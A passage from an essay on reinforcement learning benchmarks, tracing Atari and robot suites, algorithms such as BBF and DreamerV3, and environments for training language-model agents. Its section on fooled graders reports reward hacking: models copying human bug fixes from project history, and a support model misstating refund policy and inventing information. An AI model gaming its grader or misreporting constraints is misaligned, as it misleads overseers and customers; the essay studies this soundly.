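Jiang and colleagues similarly still consider the robot benchmarks they criticise useful for finding errors and comparing a program with its earlier versions. But an explanation of why an algorithm works can be as specific to a benchmark as a score is. On Atari, it may depend on the small set of actions or the type of image. Castro recommends tuning on some games and evaluating on others, but if they are all Atari games, they share these features. Researchers need at least one quite different suite to check whether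 the explanation holds more widely.

Bellemare and colleagues expected Atari to need replacing if general agents ever mastered it. They suggested moving to the Commodore 64, then to Nintendo consoles, and then to current ones. Each has hundreds of games made by independent designers, so the new tasks would keep one of Atari's main advantages.

Taboga and colleagues instead argue for moving away from games and robotics. They write that a decade of work on those tasks has improved algorithms, but that it remains unclear whether the gains extend to other areas. Their simulated buildings partly address Castro's worry about bias, because they are based on Québec's housing stock and reference models of commercial buildings rather than on tasks invented for reinforcement learning, but the researchers still chose the agent's rewards and controls.

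In the robot audit, the less used suites did better. The small model that nearly matched the best results on LIBERO reached only 18.8% on RoboCasa, compared with a best published score of 79.2%. Jiang and colleagues recommend wide variation in objects and scenes, which leaves less room for policies that rely on a few regularities. But part of the newer suites' advantage may be temporary. They have fewer published results, and the gaps between scores are still wide, which makes improvements easier to prove. These gaps will probably narrow as more teams compete.

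A public task generator can delay overfitting by supplying new tasks after an algorithm is finished, so nobody has to keep individual tasks secret. But designers can still fit their algorithms to the generator. For example, if it produces only steady winds, a helicopter controller can score well without learning to handle gusts. Whiteson and colleagues proposed hiding the generator, but researchers probably can't keep it secret for years.

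Whiteson and colleagues also suggested a method that needs no secrecy, in which the evaluator randomises the generator itself. One round of tests might use mostly steady winds and the next mostly gusts, so an algorithm would have to cope with many possible climates to score well. They warned that this could require a prohibitive number of trials.

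## What the benchmarks helped to produce

A field can overfit to its benchmarks and still make real progress on them. Atari has the longest record for checking this, because researchers have run agents on the same games for more than a decade, often giving them the same amount of experience.

### Atari at 200 million frames

DQN, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, trained on the standard 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, and Castro both mistakenly give this as about 38 hours. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without replay.

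Rainbow (2017) added six changes to DQN:

- **Double Q-learning** chooses the next action with one network and values it with another, which reduces overestimates.
- **Prioritised replay** trains more often on steps that the network predicted badly.
- **A dueling network** estimates the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action.
- **Distributional learning** predicts the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average.
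- **Noisy networks** explore by adding random noise to the network's weights.
- **n-step learning** counts several real rewards before relying on an estimate.

With n-step learning, the target of the update becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

where sₙ is the situation n steps later. When n is 3, a reward affects the estimate three steps earlier in a single update. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, cite two studies in which removing this component caused a large drop in performance. Researchers had already tried most of the six ideas separately on Atari, so the shared games made it easy to find out whether the gains added up.

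Every deep reinforcement learning agent still failed at four games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. DeepMind (2020) announced that Agent57 had beaten the human reference even on the hardest games. *GDI* (2021), which presents a rival agent, reports that Agent57 needed decades of play to do so.

### Atari in two hours

Agents on Atari 100k get 111 minutes of play in each of 26 games. That is about as long as the human tester had to practise, although the tester also had a lifetime of other experience.

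*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference on both the mean and the median within this limit. It learns a model of the game and searches through possible moves in that model before acting. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, extended it to robot tasks and improved its Atari scores. These are the results as percentages of the human reference:

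| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times more data | 2015 | 220 | 96 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 190 | 116 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125 | 49 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243 | 129 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157 | 71 |

EfficientZero came close to DQN's mean score and exceeded its median with 1/500 of the data, but it beat the human in only 14 of the 26 games. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean well above human level and a median well below it, so a few very high scores account for much of the mean. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still calls EfficientZero V2 the state of the art.

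BBF, from Schwarzer and colleagues, reached an interquartile mean above 1.0 without searching ahead. It uses a much larger network than DQN, with 15 layers, each four times the usual width. Enlarging the network of its predecessor, SR-SPR, made that agent worse, so BBF relies on several other changes:

1. It makes eight updates per step, whereas DQN makes one update every four steps.
2. Every 40,000 updates, it moves the convolutional layers halfway towards random values and restarts the later layers from scratch. This keeps the network from overfitting to its early experience.
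3. After each reset, it reduces n from 10 to 3. A large n speeds up learning at first, and a small n makes the final estimates more accurate.
4. Over the same period, it raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which gives later rewards more weight.

It also penalises large weights and learns to predict a compressed description of future screens.

Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on 26 games, so they also tested it on 29 others. Its design choices generally helped even more on the new games, and sticky actions did not significantly lower its scores. On both sets of games, BBF roughly matched DQN while using a five-hundredth of the data. This is good evidence that its advantage wasn't specific to the original 26 games, although all 55 are Atari games. A BBF run took 10 hours on half a graphics processor, while EfficientZero needed four graphics processors and about 512 CPU cores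 for 8.5 hours.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) replaced BBF's single network with five and averaged their value estimates. The interquartile mean score rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but computing time increased about eightfold. A single network of similar total size scored 0.72 and took 14 times as long as BBF. To save computation, all three agents made two updates per step. The original BBF made eight and had already passed 1.0, so 0.96 is an improvement under equal conditions but not a record.

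On the longer benchmark, Clark and colleagues' agent reached an interquartile mean of 7.6 over 60 games. It trains on 200 million frames in 12 hours on a high-end desktop computer, while DQN needed 9.5 days for the same number. The agent also learned to play Super Mario Galaxy, Mario Kart and Mortal Kombat with minimal changes to the algorithm.

In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used 57 Atari games to discover a learning algorithm, which they called Disco57. They trained a network that takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should update itself. Many agents learned with this network at the same time, and the researchers adjusted it to improve the agents' performance. Disco57's interquartile mean on those games was 13.86, according to the paper notes in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

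That score is weak evidence of generality, because the researchers had optimised the rule on the same games. Disco57's good results on Procgen and DMLab-30 are better evidence, because neither suite played a part in its discovery. A second rule, discovered on a wider set of tasks that included those two suites, was stronger still. The discovery took about 34.2 billion steps of Atari, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), an attempt to find such rules with far less experience.

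### Better algorithms or more computation

Higher scores can come from better algorithms, more experience or more computation. Dorner separated out the effect of experience by measuring how many frames successive algorithms needed to reach the same score:

sample efficiency = 1 / (number of frames needed to reach a given score)

On Atari, the best sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score, and every 11 months when the target was DQN's score. On simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months for agents that received joint positions and other measurements, and every 4 to 9 months for agents that received images.

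The largest Atari experiments grew from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, compared with about every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that about half of the progress came from using more frames. The other half came from better algorithms and more computation per frame, such as larger networks or repeated training on the same experience.

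This split is approximate because Dorner read the results off published training curves and fitted each trend to few points. Some of the apparent progress came from researchers starting to tune for small amounts of data, as with the retuned Rainbow. The trends can't continue indefinitely, since under one of them a simulated robot would learn to walk from a single step of experience within six and a half years.

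The later BBF result matches Dorner's estimate for DQN's score of one doubling in data efficiency every 11 months, although the two calculations use different summary measures. BBF appeared in May 2023, 99 months after DQN (February 2015), and its 500-fold saving in data is about nine doublings.

More training on each frame doesn't fully explain the saving in data. DQN made about 12.5 million updates over 50 million steps, while BBF reached a similar score with 800,000 updates, about a sixteenth as many, over 100,000 steps. Each BBF update takes more computation because its network is larger, so total computation did not necessarily fall by the same factor, but the saving is still difficult to attribute to computation alone.

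### One configuration for 150 tasks

Most of these agents were built for Atari. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write that reinforcement learning algorithms are often carefully tuned for specific benchmarks. The strongest evidence that researchers can avoid this is DreamerV3, which was tested on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with a single configuration (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, *Nature*, April 2025).

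DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts future observations in compressed form, along with rewards. It trains its actor on short imagined sequences from this model, and its critic on both imagined and stored real experience, with less weight on the real. To use the same settings everywhere, it has to cope with rewards of very different sizes. One of its tools is a function that compresses large numbers but keeps their order:

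symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3 predicts rewards over a set of values spaced on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a reward of 1 in Pong becomes 0.69, and a ghost worth 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man becomes 7.4. DQN's reward clipping would turn both into 1. DreamerV3 also divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that range is greater than 1, to avoid amplifying noise when rewards are rare.

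DreamerV3 beat PPO with fixed settings in every domain and matched or beat many algorithms tuned for a particular suite. On DMLab-30, it scored higher after 100 million frames than IMPALA did after a billion, although IMPALA was not designed for data efficiency.

The video game Minecraft was a harder test because training took too long for extensive tuning, so the researchers used DreamerV3's default settings. An agent has to obtain 11 other items, such as wood, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, before it can find a diamond. DreamerV3 found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, without human demonstrations. PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA found none, even though the researchers had tuned Rainbow and IMPALA for the game. An algorithm fitted only to Atari or MuJoCo would be unlikely to succeed in such a different environment.

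Some settings varied between benchmarks. The researchers chose the number of updates per step to suit each benchmark's budget, and they also varied the number of environment copies. They made Minecraft easier by shortening the time needed to break blocks. At the normal speed, an untrained agent would have to choose the same one of 25 actions about 400 times in a row, and the probability of that is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

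DreamerV3's generality also comes with some loss of performance on individual benchmarks. Its interquartile mean on Atari 100k is 0.54, about half of BBF's. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 0.42 for its own general-purpose agent and 0.41 for the one from Fujimoto and colleagues. But general agents need not always lose this much performance. EfficientZero V2 also covers both games and robots, and Wang and colleagues report that it beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data.

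### From simulated robots to language models

PPO is probably the most influential algorithm to come out of this work. Its developers at OpenAI tested it on MuJoCo robots and Atari games in 2017. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. The procedure had three main steps:

1. People wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
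2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict these preferences.
3. PPO trained the language model to write answers that the second network scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step.

When PPO is used to train a language model, the model is the policy, each action is the next piece of text, and an episode is one answer. PPO needs only the probability of each action and a reward, so researchers could extend it from robots to text without a new theory.

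PPO probably spread mainly because years of use on varied benchmarks had shown researchers that it usually works and how to set it up, including the implementation details that contribute much of its performance. High scores were probably less important. The DreamerV3 paper describes PPO as robust and widely used, but notes that it needs a lot of experience and often does worse than specialised algorithms.

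### Balloons, taxis and turbines

Another application came directly from Atari researchers. In 2020, Marc Bellemare, Pablo Samuel Castro, Marlos Machado and five colleagues published a controller for the stratospheric balloons that Loon, an Alphabet company, used to provide internet access. The controller had to keep the balloons near a point on the ground, but it could steer them only by moving them up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. It used a distributional form of Q-learning, which researchers had developed largely on Atari. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, it did better than Loon's previous controller.

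The team had to build a realistic simulator of uncertain winds, which no Atari game could provide. The project succeeded technically, but its use ended when Loon closed in 2021.

Castro lists nine other deployments, including matching drivers with riders at Lyft, managing Amazon's inventory and tuning Siemens gas turbines. Most, if not all, required a team of reinforcement learning experts. Lyft's developers, for example, reported that they needed extensive engineering, realistic simulators and parameter tuning. Sutton and Barto wrote in 1998 that applying reinforcement learning was far from routine, and Castro argues that it still is. If benchmark rankings carried over reliably to new problems, a company could choose the top algorithm and expect it to work with little adjustment.

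### Progress without a shared suite

Some of the field's best-known successes came from work on a single problem. TD-Gammon learned backgammon in the early 1990s, mainly by playing against itself, long before Atari became a benchmark. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was also built for one game, but part of its method had first succeeded on a shared benchmark. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces AlphaGo to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of a game and had already greatly improved Go programs, and to deep reinforcement learning, which had worked on Atari in 2013.

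DeepMind's later work on sorting also used an environment built for one purpose. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, the agent writes a program one processor instruction at a time. It observes the program so far and the contents of memory, and its reward depends on whether the program sorts test inputs correctly and how fast it runs. This reward measures what the designers wanted much more directly than an Atari score does, and the resulting program is useful in itself.

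There is no way to observe what the field would have lost without Atari and MuJoCo. Dorner's trends show that algorithms improved while researchers used benchmarks, but not how fast they would have improved otherwise. Researchers may also have abandoned useful ideas because the ideas didn't raise Atari scores, and those ideas leave little trace in the published record.

BBF's results on other games and DreamerV3's in Minecraft show that some improvements extend beyond the tasks researchers used to develop them. The histories of PPO and the balloon controller show that people later used methods from benchmark research elsewhere. These histories don't show that those applications would have been impossible without the benchmarks, or that the highest-scoring algorithm is the best choice for a new problem.

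## Environments for training language model agents

InstructGPT's reward came from a network that predicted people's preferences. Starting with OpenAI's o1, laboratories also trained language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They have since added tasks that take many actions, such as fixing a bug in a large program or updating customer records.

Barber and Denain asked 18 people at laboratories and environment companies about environments for training language model agents, for the research group Epoch AI, around the start of 2026. Such an environment consists of the actions a model can take and the files, programs or simulated website those actions affect. A task adds a written instruction and a *grader*, usually a program or another language model that scores the result. In a coding environment, for example, the model edits a software project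 and the grader runs the project's tests. In a copy of the Airbnb website, the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and the grader checks its answer.

Laboratories use these environments much more for training than for testing. An employee of a company that builds them estimated that customers requested training environments 10 to 20 times as often as benchmarks. Researchers usually trained and tested an Atari agent on the same game, but a laboratory that trains a model on a copy of one website wants the model to work on other websites too.

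### One episode in a calendar

Calendar Gym is a simulated calendar service built by the data company Turing. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes its parts, from which one can put together a typical episode. Suppose the task is to give Alice writer access to Bob's project calendar:

1. The training program calls `reset`, which loads a database of sample users, calendars and events. The model receives the task text.
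2. The model asks which tools exist and gets a list of more than 25.
3. It calls `calendars_list` and finds the project calendar, `bob-projects`, among Bob's other calendars.
4. It calls `acl_insert`, the tool that adds an access rule, with the calendar's identifier, Alice's user name and the role "writer".
5. The environment changes the database and reports success, or returns an error that the model can try to correct.
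6. The grader inspects the database and the training program receives the reward.

The grader's check amounts to this:

```
count the access rules where
    calendar = bob-projects
    user     = alice_manager
    role     = writer or owner
pass if the count is 1
```

The check needs no human judge and accepts any sequence of actions that produces the right result. But it also passes a model that makes Alice an owner, which is more than the task required, or one that deletes Bob's meetings in the process.

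Turing also gives a sample reward function that adds 1 for each successful tool call, subtracts 0.5 for each failed one and makes small adjustments for speed and choice of tool. If this were the only reward, a model could score highly without completing its task, just as the CoastRunners agent collected points without finishing the race. The episode above would earn about 3.5 points, while a model that listed the same calendars 100 times would earn about 100.

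To learn from the rewards, many laboratories have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO, computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1 each, while the rest receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

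Builders therefore have to match the difficulty of tasks to the model's ability. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. One person suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

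### OpenEnv

Laboratories and environment companies had built their software with different interfaces, as researchers had before Gym. OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face, restores a common interface. On 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts open standards for AI agents, announced that it had taken on the project.

OpenEnv keeps Gym's `reset` and `step` and adds `state`, which returns information about the episode. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation calls this interface "Gymnasium-style". The same calls can run Atari games, a web browser or a calendar.

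OpenEnv normally runs the environment as a server in a container, an isolated package that includes the software the environment needs. This keeps the environment separate from the agent, as in RL-Glue but not Gym. In Calendar Gym, each session has its own database, so many copies of a model can practise at once without changing one another's calendars.

Some OpenEnv environments offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AI applications also use outside training. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) explains that the training program controls the episode through `reset` and `step`, while MCP describes the tools available to the model. A model can therefore train with the same kind of tool interface it will use after deployment.

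Turing's example messages have a single `done` flag, which Gymnasium had split into separate flags for termination and truncation. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of the next state, so it avoids the error in learning targets that a single flag caused. But the designer still has to decide whether a model that ran out of steps has failed.

A common interface also does not standardize how tasks are worded, which can greatly affect how often models succeed. When Turing asked models to give Alice access to a calendar, they succeeded 89% of the time if the task contained the calendar's exact identifier, but 41% of the time if it described the calendar in ordinary language. Some models picked the first calendar that seemed to match, and others invented an identifier.

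Turing also examined 500 failed tool calls. In 51% of them, the model chose the right tool but gave it wrong arguments, such as the invalid role "admin" instead of "owner", and in 23% it chose the wrong tool. Turing sells environments and doesn't name the models or say how many attempts it made, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. They do show that two benchmarks with the same tools and database could give very different scores.

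### The market for environments

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly said that a task costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

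A bad task can waste computing worth more than the task's price. The environment company Mechanize estimated that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. One laboratory researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

Environments for mathematics and coding came first because their results are easy to check. Interviewees expected the most growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and for longer tasks that involve several programs.

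Buyers can pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. Exclusivity can give a company an advantage, but it removes one of the main benefits of a benchmark, because outside researchers can't rerun the environment or check how closely it resembles a public test. If a laboratory bought hundreds of tasks similar to those in a coding benchmark, outsiders couldn't tell whether its higher score reflected a general improvement. Small robot policies trained specially for SimplerEnv had already shown how well training for a particular benchmark can raise scores on it.

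Researchers have moved away from the older suites too. Luo and colleagues studied more than 2,000 papers and found that the field had divided into work with language models and work without them. Even in the work without them, the share on games fell from 12.6% in 2015–2019 to 3.0% since 2020, and the share on robotics fell from 30.4% to 15.9%. Optimisation and operations, which includes delivery routes and power grids, now makes up 48.6%. These are shares of a growing literature, so the number of papers on games may have fallen less or not at all. Luo and colleagues warn that the shift towards industry may reflect short-term trends in deployment.

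### When the grader can be fooled

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Coding tasks provide a well-known example. A designer restores a project to its state before people fixed a bug, then asks the model to fix that bug. The grader runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass.

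However, software projects usually come with a record of their changes. If the designer leaves later changes in that record, the model can look up the human fix and copy it. Barber and Denain cite a case of this on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The copied fix works and passes the tests, so the model gets full reward even though it may not have learned to find bugs. Removing the later changes prevents this, but builders say that finding all such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Barber and Denain also note that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

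A reward can also encourage bad behaviour that the grader never examines. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam et al., 2026) describes a customer-support environment at Uber in which the model can look up orders, issue refunds and lock accounts. A model could, for example, issue the correct refund but misstate the company's refund policy. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the model misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward. It made up information in about 3.8% of episodes.

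They therefore added checks for forbidden changes and unexpected new records, and compared the model's factual claims with what the tools had returned. They don't report how many episodes they examined or how much the checks helped, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

Graders can also give good work low scores. When Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, trained a model to paint with code, the scoring software sometimes timed out and returned zero, the same score it would give a terrible painting. With GRPO, a false zero also lowers the group's average, which raises the advantage of the other attempts. Paniego changed the program to leave the timed-out attempts out of the comparison.

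### The Oracle Performance Gap

Even a perfect grader doesn't show whether a model can solve new kinds of tasks. To check this, researchers usually train the model on one part of a dataset, the *training split*, and test it on another, the *test split*. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025, revised version published July 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked whether this method is still informative for reinforcement learning with language models.

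They trained one copy of a model on the training split and another, the "oracle", directly on the test questions. They then gave both copies the test and calculated the *Oracle Performance Gap*:

gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

This gap compares the oracle with another model on the same questions, unlike the generalisation gap. If the oracle does much better, the test contains something the other model could not learn from the training split, and a method that generalises better could gain some of the missing points. If the gap is near zero, access to the test questions brought no real advantage, so the benchmark cannot show much difference in how well methods generalise.

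Chen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them with GRPO. The benchmarks were three collections of mathematics problems and HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions. These are the larger model's scores in percent, with the gap for ordinary supervised training in the last column:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap | Gap, supervised |
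|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.1 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5 | 32.0 |

The gaps for the smaller model ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%. They also stayed small with another reinforcement learning algorithm, with a Llama model and on three more sets of questions.

### Other explanations for the small gap

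The result is consistent, but it may reflect the training method more than the benchmarks. The oracle was meant to show the best score a model could reach by memorising the test, yet it still got 26% of the MATH questions wrong after training on them. By contrast, the maze agents tested by Zhang and colleagues had memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly.

GRPO makes this kind of memorisation difficult. The reward indicates whether an answer was right but not what the correct answer is, and a question the model never solves provides no signal. Chen and colleagues also used a low learning rate and a penalty for moving far from the original model. When they weakened that penalty by a factor of 50, the gap on MATH rose from 0.28% to 1.58%. The gap is still small, but the increase is consistent with the penalty having limited memorisation.

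Another possibility is that training mainly brought out abilities the models already had. The larger model scored 73.6% when trained on only a tenth of the MATH training problems, almost the same as when trained on all of them. If a few hundred problems are enough to bring out an existing skill, the choice of problems may hardly matter. Luo and colleagues cite a similar interpretation of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, all of which are common in pretraining data.

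That earlier text may also have included some of the test questions. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because training improved the scores, but a model that has seen a question before can still get better at answering it.

The supervised comparison also has problems. On MATH, supervised training on the test questions lowered the larger model's score from 68.8% to 64.2%, so the large gap doesn't show how well a sound supervised method would generalise. For HeadQA, the scores listed for the models before training match those of the supervised oracles to two decimal places. One set is probably a copying error, so the apparent 23-point improvement on that benchmark is uncertain.

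The error bars come from testing each trained model ten times, not from retraining it with new seeds, so they leave out variation between training runs, one of the main sources of randomness. The study covers questions with a single answer, so it doesn't show whether the gap would be near zero for long tasks with tools, such as those in Calendar Gym.

A benchmark with a near-zero gap may therefore still distinguish between some methods. Both versions of the larger model failed more than half of the DeepScaler problems. An algorithm that solved some of those would score higher on the test, whichever split it trained on.

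### Three stress tests

Chen and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that the usual scores might not show. They sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. Among the larger models, average scores over all levels ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest problems, however, the model trained on the easiest level scored 52%, while the one trained on the hardest level scored 64%.

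The second model was tested on problems it had trained on, so part of its lead may come from memorisation. In a further test on new problems, the smaller model's average rose from 69.0% to 78.5% after training on hard problems, and to 72.0% after training on the easiest. But Chen and colleagues used scores on that same test to choose which saved version of each model to report, a practice that had also inflated results on the robot benchmark LIBERO.

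The second test measured how far a skill carries over. They trained each model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five groups that were less and less like them:

| Change in score, in percentage points | Closest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Larger model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models suggests that the benefit shrinks with distance. The evidence that training did harm is weaker, because each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points means two fewer problems solved.

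For the third test, another language model rewrote problems to include a false rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The larger model scored 74.8% on standard problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and in some cases it ignored the new rule and used the normal one. The standard score doesn't reveal this serious weakness. But Chen and colleagues don't report how the models did on these problems before reinforcement learning, so the test can't show whether training caused the weakness.

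### Starting from a trained model

As with older benchmarks, researchers training language model agents need several training seeds, a test they haven't used to choose a model, and fixed versions of each environment. They also need to read what the model did, because a reward can score the final state correctly without reflecting how the model reached it.

Lessons that assume an untrained agent need more care when applied to language models. The human-normalised Atari scale sets zero at the score of random play, but a better baseline for a language model is its score before reinforcement learning. GRPO raised the smaller Qwen model's score on MATH from 62.2% to 64.6%, a gain of only 2.4 percentage points. Two algorithms also have to start from the same model, or the comparison will partly measure differences in the models' prior abilities.

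The amount of experience an agent uses in an environment is also a less informative measure of efficiency for language models. Atari 100k gives every agent the same two hours of play, and the agents usually start with random networks. A language model may need few attempts at a calendar task because its training data already included a lot of text about calendars and software. Counting only those attempts would make the learning algorithm seem more efficient than it is.

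Exploration has changed for the same reason. An Atari agent had to find its first reward in Montezuma's Revenge by trial and error, whereas a language model can often guess a sensible first action from the instruction. Environment builders can also remove tasks the model never solves or provide examples for it to imitate. This makes training practical, but the resulting suite provides little evidence of how an algorithm would perform on problems the model cannot guess how to begin.

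Training on several kinds of task can help or hurt performance. A single agent trained on all of DMLab-30 did slightly better than specialists trained on individual tasks. In language model experiments cited by Luo and colleagues, training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles but slightly reduced coding ability. Training on mathematics and puzzles together reduced coding performance by about 23%, which tests of only mathematics and puzzles would not have shown. Adding code to the training mix prevented such a large drop.
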